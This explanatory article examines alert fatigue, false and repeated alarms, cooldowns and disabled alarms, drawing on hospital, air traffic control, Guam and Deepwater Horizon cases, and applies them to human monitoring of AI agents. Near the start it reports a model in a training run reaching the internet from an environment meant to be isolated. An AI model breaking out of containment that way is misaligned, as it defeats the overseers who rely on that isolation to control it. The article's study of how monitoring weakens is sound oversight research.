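# Alert fatigue and notification cooldowns in AI safety monitoring

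## Alerts, pages and what alert fatigue means

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts after receiving many that needed no action. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors and nurses work among machines that sound alarms all day, but the same problem now arises in monitoring AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that runs code, searches files and uses other tools, often for hours without anyone watching. Agents do far more than people could check, so developers use monitoring software that alerts a person when something looks wrong. If most of the alerts are false, or if forty of them concern one fault, the person may start to respond late or stop responding.

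### From an agent's action to a person's response

In September 2026, a model in a live OpenAI training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that the company had meant to isolate. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review it three minutes later. These times come from OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), as reported in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

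The steps between a model's action and the human reaction differ, though news reports and companies often call all of them "alerts". A *flag* is a monitor's mark on one action or session as a possible problem, and it need not be reported to anyone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, for instance, describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended) across a training run to see whether a bad habit is emerging. Researchers can plot many such flags as a line on a chart. An *alert* is a record, made from one or more flags, that goes to a person or a queue for attention. An alert may not be urgent. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a system that reviewed agents' sessions after they had ended and sent the suspicious ones to people for review.

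A *page* is an alert that interrupts a named person, who is expected to respond immediately, at any hour. An alert in a queue can wait until someone reads it. SecurityWeek reported that under OpenAI's security updates, high-priority alerts from the monitoring system immediately page internal staff. A medical review, *Patient monitoring alarms in the ICU and in the operating room*, traces the word "alarm" to the Latin *ad arma* or the French *à l'arme*, "to your weapons", and a page is an alarm in that old sense.

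The person who receives the page then acknowledges it by pressing a button or replying, and the paging software records that somebody has taken the matter on. If nobody acknowledges it, the software escalates. *Escalation* means sending an unanswered or worsening alert to another person or through a more urgent channel, such as a phone call after a text message. According to *Incidents & Escalation*, a manual page from the small alarm service OpenAlarm, escalation runs until someone acknowledges the incident, but acknowledging it does not end the incident.

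The response is what the person then does about the *incident*, which is one underlying problem, however many flags, alerts or pages it produces. At OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit, responders review the evidence, examine the affected systems and take steps to contain the damage, and some critical alerts also pause the affected workload automatically while they investigate. As part of its response in the September case, OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened its containment. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and that training resumed on 1 October.

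Human review came within eighteen minutes of the breach, which is quick. But this is a single case, reported by the company that ran the system, and it is weak evidence of how the same people would respond to their fortieth page in an uneventful week.

### Who receives the alerts

*Operators* are the people who receive alerts and act on them, and they can come from different teams. According to NDTV Profit, when OpenAI has paging enabled, high-priority security alerts typically reach members of its security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. Security staff can recognize an intrusion, and the people who run the training know what the model was meant to be doing at the time.

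On-call engineers, who take turns responding to problems with a company's software, had pages to answer long before AI agents came along. Their load may be growing. In ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’*, Arnaud Lagarde of PagerDuty says that his customers' systems produce more and more events, and that agents now write more of the code and leave some of it brittle. PagerDuty sells incident-response software, which gives him a reason to overstate the problem. Still, an engineer who takes on AI safety pages may well be answering several other kinds already.

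Some operators have no connection with the developer. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for select external deployments of its most capable models, where it does not routinely escalate flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The person deciding whether an agent has misbehaved may therefore be an ordinary user, such as an accountant who asked the agent for a spreadsheet. Users who supervise coding agents are in a similar position whenever the agent stops and asks them to approve a command. The request works much like a page because it interrupts a particular person and waits for an answer.

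All of these people respond to monitoring that covers a great deal of activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

### Fatigue and its three sources

Definitions of alert fatigue all describe people responding less well to alerts, but they include different behaviors. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient safety primer funded by a US government health agency, describes busy workers who become desensitized to safety alerts and so ignore them or fail to respond appropriately. UCSF's 2014 report on a study of heart monitors at its own hospital includes clinicians who turn the alarms off. Issitt's *Alarm Fatigue* (2024) describes people who react more slowly or fail to notice the sound.

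All three centre on desensitization, which is hard to observe. A fall in response is easier to measure, but it doesn't show the cause. An operator may have stopped noticing the tone, or may have correctly learned that it seldom means anything. PSNet's primer acknowledges that the vast majority of alerts from drug-ordering software are clinically inconsequential, so in most cases clinicians *should* ignore them. The harm comes when clinicians, out of habit, also ignore an alert that warns of a serious injury.

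Alerts that need no action have three sources, and each calls for a different repair.

A *false alarm* is an alert for a condition that was not present. For example, a monitor might report that an agent is stealing a password when the agent is reading a dummy file that belongs to its test. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct, so false alarms lower it. Precision also depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how often the condition occurs among everything monitored. When real trouble is very rare, even an accurate monitor can produce more false alarms than correct alerts. Alerts were rare in the OpenAI system that Tarre described. The monitor produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level over tens of millions of trajectories (records of individual agent runs), which is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs. This alert rate is not the base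 rate, because it includes any false alarms and leaves out whatever the monitor missed.

A *nuisance alarm* is an alert for a real condition that needs no action from the person who receives it. For example, if an agent tries a forbidden download and the surrounding system blocks it, a security engineer who gets paged about the attempt has nothing to do. A researcher who studies why models attempt such things may very much want the same alert, so it isn't a nuisance for her as long as it arrives in the morning and not overnight.

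Published figures often mix these two sources. OpenAnesthesia's *Clinical Alarms and Alarm Fatigue* cites a study of elective heart surgery in which the equipment sounded an average of 1.2 alarms a minute, and 80 percent of them had no therapeutic consequence. Some were presumably sensor errors, and others were accurate readings that the surgical team already expected. Better sensors would prevent only the errors. APSF (2019), the newsletter of an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, says that researchers have historically used different words for alarms and warnings interchangeably, and that this complicates attempts to deal with excessive alarms.

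A monitor can send repeated notifications for one incident even when it makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent tries to reach a forbidden address once a minute for three hours, and the monitor correctly flags every attempt. If each flag becomes a page, the engineer on call receives 180 pages with 100 percent precision, though one would have been enough for her to act on. By evening she has put her phone out of sight and may miss a page about a different agent.

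Those 179 repeats could be classed as nuisance alarms, since they required no new action from her, but the first page did need action. An organisation that abolished that type of page to stop the repeats would have lost the first page too. Hospital equipment can produce the same pattern by design. OpenAnesthesia describes "latched" alarms, which, once triggered, keep sounding until someone silences them at the monitor.

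The usual fix for repeated alerts is *deduplication*, which merges signals from the same incident into one alert. The software treats signals as the same incident when they match on a set of fields called the *grouping key*. In the example, the key could be the agent's session and the forbidden address. A *cooldown* is the minimum time after a notification before the software may send another for the same grouping key. With a 30-minute cooldown, the engineer would have received six pages instead of 180. Neither deduplication nor a cooldown makes a monitor more accurate.

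### Where the term came from

Issitt identifies a 1974 report by the Emergency Care Research Institute, an American patient-safety organisation, as the first documented study of alarm fatigue. According to PSNet, much of the later literature on *alert* fatigue developed from studies of computerized order entry, the software that doctors use to prescribe drugs and that warns them on screen about interactions and doses. People rarely discussed the problem before electronic health records became widespread. The studies of ordering software consistently found that fatigue increases with exposure to alerts.

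PSNet cites a 2014 study in which the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds generated more than 2 million alerts in a month, which it translates into 187 warnings per patient per day. But 2 million alerts a month over 66 beds is about 1,000 per bed per day, so the 187 must count only some of them, probably the ones that made a sound. Either figure is far more than a nurse could treat as urgent. PSNet also mentions a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to failures to heed monitor alarms, but notes that few studies have quantified the harm.

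Chemical plants and refineries developed the same problem in a different way. In their older control rooms, every alarm needed its own light and wiring on a panel, and adding one often meant removing another. From the mid-1980s, digital control systems let engineers create an alarm by typing in a value, and people soon put alarms on nearly everything.

Alerts are also easy to add in software monitoring, where a new one may take only a line of configuration. It is unclear when people in software operations and security began to speak of alert fatigue. They may plausibly have borrowed the term directly from medicine, but this is not documented. In *The security alerts you ignore are the ones that matter*, Boles (2026) warns security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers and networks, about the risk of ignoring low-level alerts.

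Hospital findings need some caution when applied to AI monitoring. A nurse can often see within seconds, by looking at the patient, that a sensor has slipped, but a responder may have to read a long transcript to tell that an agent was flagged by mistake. Each false alarm could therefore take longer to resolve than it does on a ward, though there may be far fewer of them.

### Degrees of withdrawal

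People seldom go straight from answering every alarm to turning the alarms off. The mildest form of disengagement is responding more slowly. After nine pages that revealed no problem, for example, an operator might finish lunch before opening the tenth. This delay can be seen by comparing the times of pages and acknowledgements.

Acknowledging without reading is much harder to see, because the operator presses the button to stop the noise or the escalation and the records then show an excellent response time. The best-known example is drug-ordering software. PSNet reports that clinicians override the vast majority of its warnings, even those marked as critical. In one case from the primer, a hospitalized teenager received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the doctor who ordered it to "just ignore the alerts". New staff can evidently learn the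 habit from experienced staff without going through the false alarms themselves.

An operator can also filter the alerts into an email folder or chat channel that nobody opens. The monitor still works and its messages still arrive, so nothing changes at the sending end.

Raising the threshold goes further, because it changes the monitor itself. Many monitors score each action and flag only those above a set value, so raising that value means fewer flags for everyone. This can be sound maintenance if someone has checked what the new setting would miss. But if someone raised it because they had a bad night on call, the actions it no longer flags won't be in a queue for anyone to check later.

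A *silence* is a rule, set by a person, that stops notifications matching a pattern, ideally for a limited time. Flags still accumulate during a silence. Silencing a fault for an hour while an engineer repairs it does little harm, and less than permanently raising a threshold, so the order of these steps is only a rough guide to their danger. Silences cause problems when the pattern is too broad or nobody set an end time.

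The last stage of alert fatigue is turning the monitor off. GE HealthCare, which makes patient monitors, cites a 2006 survey of more than 1,300 healthcare professionals by the American College of Clinical Engineering. In it, 78 percent agreed that nuisance alarms can reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms. The survey recorded respondents' beliefs about clinicians in general, and a count of disabled alarms might give a quite different result.

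## How people respond to false and repeated alarms

If an engineer opens her first alert of the month within two minutes but takes twenty minutes to open her fortieth, she may have learned that the alerts are usually false, grown used to the tone, or become too busy to respond quickly. These causes need different remedies. Changing the tone, for example, won't help if she doesn't have time to respond. Researchers have tested these explanations on students, nurses, doctors and air traffic controllers, but none of the studies described here tested people who monitor AI systems.

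### What each explanation predicts

If the engineer has learned that the pages are usually wrong, her response should depend on the monitor's precision. She should keep answering a monitor whose pages are right nine times out of ten, however often it pages her, and lose interest in one whose pages are right one time in ten. A week's holiday would not change her response, because she would return with the same opinion of the monitor. Better precision would help, but only after she had seen enough correct pages to revise that opinion.

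*Habituation* is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) draws on a theory that a person forms a mental model of the stimulus at the first exposure and unconsciously compares later ones with it. When they match, the brain inhibits the response. This happens whether or not an alarm is accurate, so the engineer would habituate to correct pages as well as false ones. Her response should partly recover after a rest or if the page looks or sounds different. Neither would restore it if she had only learned that the monitor was unreliable.

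If a responder is slow because she is short of time, the monitor's record of false alarms doesn't affect how quickly she answers. She will answer later when she has three other incidents open than when she has none.

Distrust, habituation and workload can all weaken a person's response to alarms at the same time. Forty false pages in an evening give an on-call engineer evidence that the monitor is unreliable, expose her to the same tone forty times and take time she needed for other work. A study that only counts alarms and responses will therefore have trouble telling these causes apart.

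### False alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested whether false alarms make warnings less credible, in experiments he described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Volunteers received a series of warnings that an electric shock was coming, and in a false alarm the shock never came. He found that false alarms weakened both people's fear and their efforts to protect themselves. The volunteers had three minutes to act, but most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so the later warnings apparently prompted few of the others to act. Because Breznitz controlled the false alarms, his experiments can show cause and effect, but fear of a shock is quite different from an engineer's irritation at phone alerts.

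People usually respond less often to unreliable alarms rather than ignoring them altogether. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 percent of their participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true, so if 60 percent of the alarms were true, they answered about 60 percent. The remaining 10 percent or so took an all-or-none approach. The learning explanation predicts that responses will follow an alarm's reliability, as most participants' responses did.

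Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true. A person who matches by answering 25 alarms at random will catch only about six of the 25 real problems. To be right as often as possible, he should ignore every alarm, which would make him right 75 times instead of about 62. If missing a real problem would do serious harm, he should answer them all. In practice, an operator can often see something about an alarm before deciding whether to answer it, and so should do better than chance.

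This effect of false alarms is harder to establish at work. In *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that the more alarms requiring no action nurses in a children's hospital had recently heard for a patient, the more slowly they responded to later alarms for that patient. These "non-actionable" alarms include both false alarms and nuisance alarms.

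This is a correlation, and nurses' lack of time could also explain it. A patient whose monitor has just sounded dozens of times may also be keeping the nurse busy. Bonafide and colleagues described the work as exploratory and acknowledged that their sample was too small for multivariable modelling, a statistical analysis that could have adjusted for such differences.

Bonafide and others later ran a larger study, which followed 38 nurses and 100 children through 551 hours of video. According to Becker's Hospital Review, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Because so few alarms needed a response, that median doesn't show how quickly nurses respond in an emergency. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response times depended partly on how long the nurse had been working and on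 the ratio of nurses to patients, which supports the lack-of-time explanation. They also depended on the severity of the child's condition, so the nurses were not treating all alarms alike. This study was also observational, so nurses were not randomly assigned to heavier or lighter shifts.

### When the alarm is silent

People also draw conclusions when an alarm stays silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish between *compliance*, the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and *reliance*, the tendency not to act while there is no alert. An engineer complies when she opens her laptop after a page, and she relies on the monitor when she goes to bed because she hasn't been paged.

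Joachim Meyer's earlier work implied that these two responses might be independent. Compliance should depend on precision, because an alert that is usually wrong is a poor reason to act. Reliance should depend on how often silence means nothing is wrong. If a monitor gives many false alarms but never misses a problem, people should answer its alerts slowly but trust its silence completely.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; experiment published as a journal article in 2007). Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 scored trials, and the student had to press a key when it did. One group had no alarm, and the other three had alarms that behaved differently from one another.

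| Alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Mean response time on true-alarm trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (comparable trials) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

Both faulty alarms were right on 48 of 80 trials, but misses and false alarms had very different effects. Misses did not slow the students' response when the alarm did sound. False alarms made students slower than those who had no alarm, and worse at telling a real failure from a normal reading. Students who got false alarms still responded to 93 percent of the correct alarms, so they mainly complied later rather than less often, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms.

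The false alarms also reduced reliance, which the independence theory did not predict. The alarm never missed a failure, so these students could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Yet even when the alarm was silent, they followed the target worse than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to see the whole system as error-prone, without distinguishing false alarms from misses.

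The experimenters controlled the errors, so this is causal evidence, but each group had only about eight students. The experimenters also told the students in advance which type of error to expect, so the slower responses could reflect that knowledge rather than experience with the alarm. The group with false alarms heard 72 alarms, compared with 40 in the group with a perfect alarm, so repetition increased along with inaccuracy.

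People who stopped relying on an AI monitor would probably respond differently. A student who distrusts an alarm can check the gauge, but a reviewer who distrusts an AI monitor can't read millions of agent runs herself. She might ask for more spot checks, or she might worry and do nothing.

Some people don't have alert fatigue because they don't rely on their alerts. A clinician interviewed for the hospital study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on the alerts in their record system because they were ineffective, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A questionnaire about fatigue could therefore find very little at that hospital, even though staff don't rely on the alerts.

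### Repeated alarms

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on repeated alerts. The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. In that period, their software displayed about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

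Ancker and colleagues found that a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19 percent of them, either by clicking "accept" or by opening the suggested set of orders. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. For the median clinician, repeats made up 26 percent of reminders and 32 percent of drug warnings.

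The acceptance rate for reminders was 30 percent lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would therefore be expected to accept 14 percent at four and about 10 percent at five. Separately, the rate was 10 percent lower, also in relative terms, for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Acceptance of drug warnings was also lower when more of them were repeats, but the association was weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of those warnings, which left little room for a further fall.

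Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. This is evidence that workload alone doesn't lower acceptance, but yearly totals are a crude measure of time pressure. A part-time doctor may still be rushed in every appointment and lack time for five reminders in one visit.

The researchers also looked for desensitization, expecting acceptance rates to start high and then decline. Only six newly introduced reminders had enough data, covering 46 clinicians. One followed the expected pattern, but it was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and many who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the other three showed no clear trend.

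Ancker and colleagues concluded that their results favoured *cognitive overload*, in which people have too much information and too little time or attention to pick out what matters. This combines two of the explanations above. Clinicians may have learned that repeats seldom contain anything new, and several reminders at once may leave too little time for each. The case against habituation is weaker, because these clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders in the same format and may have habituated to it before the six new ones appeared. An earlier study that the paper cites did find that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 percent to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

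All of Ancker's figures are correlations, and the link between repeats and low acceptance may exist partly because low acceptance causes repeats. If a clinician ignores a reminder about a vaccine, the software is likely to show it again, whereas giving the vaccine may remove the need for it. In the study, clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88 percent of its repeats, compared with 52 percent if they had accepted it the first time. Repetition may have annoyed the clinicians who kept overriding a reminder, or they may have had the same good reason to decline each time.

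Vance and colleagues tested habituation more directly. In their first experiment, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days and rated the severity of computer security warnings. Half of the 40 warnings always looked the same, and the others changed between showings, for example by turning red or jiggling. As the warnings recurred, activity in visual areas of the brain declined and participants' eyes settled on the warnings less often. Both measures declined more slowly for the changing warnings. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline over the week.

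These participants saw 260 images a day, far more than people would see in ordinary use. In the second experiment, students used their own phones to download and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers had secretly built, which listed the permissions each app requested before the student downloaded it. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average.

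The share of risky apps refused fell from 87 percent to 55 percent among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76 percent among the 47 whose warnings changed in appearance. The researchers had assigned students at random, so the 21-point gap is good evidence that varying the warnings slowed the decline. Learning can't easily explain the gap, because the warnings were equally accurate in both groups. But the analysis excluded 32 of the original 134 students, who had stopped taking part within the first seven days.

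The evidence on the decline itself is weaker, because the study had no comparison group that did the same task for three weeks without seeing the warnings. Students may have become bored with the task. They may also have noticed that nothing bad happened after they installed a risky app, which would be learning, not habituation. Even so, the result is a reason to avoid sending an engineer 180 correct pages about one agent, because each page may make her slightly less likely to look properly at the next one.

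### Why air traffic controllers were different

If false alarms reliably made people respond worse, the effect would probably show up in air traffic control, where many conflict alerts are false. These alerts tell a controller that two aircraft may be about to come too close to each other. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 conflict alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports. A conference paper from the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives the number of facilities as five. Overall, 45 percent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 percent.

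Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. They found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly, so the lower response rate did not indicate a problem.

The controllers could watch the traffic themselves, so they often saw a conflict developing on their screens and told a pilot to change course before the alert appeared. When an alert did appear, they could compare it with what they knew about the two aircraft. An earlier report on American control facilities, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, likewise found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief.

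Student pilots in a simulator behaved differently from the controllers. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), the students performed a task similar to flying while monitoring a display for conflicts with other aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with them less and performed better on the flying task. They were less experienced than the controllers and had another demanding task. No lives depended on the result, which may have made the alerts easier to ignore.

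The proportion of false alerts may also matter. More than half of the alerts in the controllers' study were true, compared with the one in 235 that needed action on the children's ward. In some air traffic systems, a much larger share of alerts are false or unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91 percent of the warnings about low-flying aircraft at en-route centres were nuisance alerts. At a West African control centre, expert reviewers classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The controllers' study is therefore a poor guide to how controllers respond to alerts in such systems.

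The 2009 study shows that a high rate of false alerts need not lead to slow or missing responses, at least among skilled people who can see the situation for themselves. It doesn't prove that false alerts had no effect on its controllers. It was observational and covered five facilities, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Few people who receive pages about AI agents are in that position. A security engineer woken by a page at night has not been following the agent, so she has nothing to compare the alert with. A researcher who has been watching the same training run all afternoon is more like the controller and might recognize a false alarm at a glance. The same monitor could produce a cry-wolf effect for the engineer but not for the researcher, though nobody appears to have tested this.

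## Why operators switch alarms off

A page interrupts an engineer even if she decides not to act on it. Her phone wakes her, she looks at the screen, and she may then lie awake for half an hour. Turning pages off spares her the interruption as well as the work of responding, and she has to do it only once.

Turning pages off discards more information than ignoring them. An operator who ignores a page has usually glanced at it and may still get up for one that looks unusual, but once she turns pages off, she sees none of them. If her team shares the setting, the colleague who takes over next week won't get pages either and may think the quiet means that all is well.

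### The operator's calculation

Operators immediately lose sleep or an hour of work every time they are paged. Only the rare page that reports a real problem brings any benefit, and much of that benefit may go to other people.

Suppose answering a page takes the engineer *c* units of effort, a share *p* of pages report a problem she can act on, and she personally gains *b* from catching one. Answering is worthwhile for her if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, or equivalently if *b* is greater than *c*/*p*. Her employer makes a similar comparison but replaces *b* with *H*, all the harm her response prevents.

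Suppose a broken night costs her the equivalent of $100 and one page in 200 is real. Catching each real problem then costs 200 broken nights, or $20,000. If catching it saves the company $1 million, the company should want her to answer every page. But if her own stake is only $5,000, perhaps because she would avoid some blame and an unpleasant week, she does better to turn the pages off. These figures are invented, but whenever *c*/*p* is greater than *b* and less than *H*, disabling the alarm is reasonable for the individual and harmful to the organisation.

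An operator's own experience will probably make the pages look even less useful than they are. If she gets 20 pages a month and one in 200 is real, she has a 74 percent chance of going three months without a real one. By then she would have lost sleep 60 times and seen no benefit.

The organisation should also want the alarm off if *c*/*p* is greater than *H*, because the burden of answering the pages then outweighs the harm this prevents. This can happen when a second monitor would catch the same problems, or when the page arrives too late for anyone to act.

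Repeated pages can make an accurate monitor as unattractive as one that raises false alarms. The engineer who got 180 correct pages about one agent would gain almost as much from turning them off as if they had been false. A user who turns off a coding agent's approval prompts because most are routine makes a similar trade-off.

Few operators do this calculation at three in the morning, but it explains why one might reasonably want an alarm off. A tired operator probably gives even more weight to the next hour's sleep.

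### Disuse

In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin published a short paper for alarm designers, *Why are people turning off our alarms?*, in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms commonly cause *disuse*, their term for the neglect or underuse of automation. Disuse includes both ignoring an alarm and switching it off. The false alarms often occur because designers ignore the base rate when they weigh false alarms against missed problems.

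Parasuraman and Riley also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this will affect its operators. Abuse can lead to disuse, so an operator who switches an alarm off may be reacting to decisions that other people made years earlier. But the review also found large differences between individuals, which make it hard to predict who will use a piece of automation, and two engineers who receive the same pages may well respond differently.

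### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into a hill about three nautical miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard.

The radar system at Guam included a *minimum safe altitude warning*, software that alerts air traffic controllers by sight and sound when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed it in 1990 to cover a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles. In February 1995, a new version began blocking every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar, which left only a one-mile-wide ring at the outer edge, less than 4 percent of the original area.

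According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Controlled Flight into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the Guam control facility submitted the change that blocked the warning, the FAA's regional office approved it, and the agency's technical centre in New Jersey modified the software. They wanted to get rid of numerous nuisance warnings. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) adds that staff had reportedly agreed to use the change only until they found a better solution, but nobody had documented the agreement. The FAA's 1996 software update kept the block, so the warning had been almost entirely off for about 30 months when Flight 801 crashed.

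FAA evaluators recorded the blocked warning in July 1995, but only as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. Their report on a second evaluation, in April 1997, didn't mention it.

After the crash, investigators ran a simulation with the original settings and found that the system would have alerted controllers about 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to tell the airport tower, the tower to radio the crew and the crew to climb. It named the blocked warning as a contributing factor. The probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to check what he was doing.

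The 64 seconds would have helped only if the approach controller had reacted, and he had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it to the tower. He apparently missed a low-altitude warning on a separate radar system, whose alerts the FAA had not blocked. It was displayed from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds afterwards. But that warning was only visual, while the blocked system would also have made a sound. The NTSB's conclusion is therefore plausible, though nobody can be sure the message would have reached the pilots in time.

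The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with its settings adjusted to produce fewer false alerts. Controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day while work on the problem continued. The agency could evidently have reduced false alerts earlier without switching the warning off, although it had far more reason to look for a way after 228 people had died.

Controllers at Guam had an obvious reason to ask for relief from the alarms. The regional office and the technical centre presumably heard none of them, but they also agreed to the change. The conflict between one tired operator and her employer therefore explains only part of this case.

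### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was working on in the Gulf of Mexico. The gas exploded, and 11 of the 126 people aboard died. Transocean owned and operated the rig, which BP had hired.

Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal hearing that part of the alarm system had been "inhibited". The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) records his testimony that it was standard practice to set a number of detectors to show gas on the control panel without sounding an alarm, because false alarms at night would wake the crew.

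Williams asked about the settings in 2009 and was told that the company "didn't want people looking up at 3 a.m. to a false alarm", according to WBUR's *Worker* (2010). PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says* reports that the alarm had been off for a year before the explosion. Williams said he had raised this with his supervisors, who told him the orders were to keep it that way, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

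Transocean responded with statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms. *Critical Alarms*, published by the shipping news site gCaptain, also disputed the popular account that the crew had simply turned the alarms off to get some sleep. It argued that inhibiting an alarm on this make of control system stops the automatic actions that would follow, such as waking everyone aboard, but that the people on watch still hear the alarm.

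The events of that night partly support gCaptain. The Coast Guard found that the officer on watch on the bridge knew of several gas alarms before the first explosion. She did not shut down the engines, which could ignite gas, or warn the engine control room, because she had no training or procedure for doing so. The investigators thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. But it would also have cut the power that held the rig above the well, so the right choice was not obvious.

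The inhibited setting mattered more to everyone else aboard. The general alarm had to be sounded by hand, and the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2012) reports that the bridge crew did so only after two explosions. Williams believed that a fully working system would probably have sounded earlier. An earlier alarm might have let some people leave the most dangerous areas, but they would have had little time. The Coast Guard puts both the assistant driller's call for help and the explosions at about 9.50 pm.

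An earlier alarm would not have stopped the gas, and the National Academies committee judged that ignition was "all but inevitable" once the crew had lost control of the well. The Coast Guard lists the bypassed gas alarms, poor maintenance and a lack of training among many deficiencies that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit. The inhibited alarm therefore probably contributed less to the deaths here than the blocked warning did at Guam.

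This case also differs from the operator's calculation. False alarms would have woken the same crew who were in danger if a real alarm failed to sound. The crew had a strong personal reason to want a working alarm, but real gas emergencies were rare, and false alarms would have woken them more often.

### Whether repetition is to blame

Neither case shows that repeated alerts about one incident lead people to switch alarms off. The recorded motive in both was false or nuisance alarms, and the investigators did not count how many alerts concerned the same event. The closest example of repetition is in an anonymous post in a gCaptain forum thread, *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, which describes many alarms from one cause, all of them false. The poster, who claimed to have worked on the rig, said that moving one piece of pipe-handling equipment in and out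 would set off the gas sensor beneath it.

The case against repeated correct pages is therefore indirect. The calculation predicts that people will want to get rid of them. The clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, but declining a reminder is a much smaller step than disabling the software.

Poor controls explain part of what happened on Deepwater Horizon. The same forum writer recalled that the crew on another Transocean rig had two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before it woke everyone, so they usually had no reason to inhibit anything. The post is unverified, and its writer also remembered false alarms as rare on that rig, which would also have reduced the temptation to inhibit alarms. Still, a short delay like this lets the person on watch stop a false alarm without disabling later alarms.

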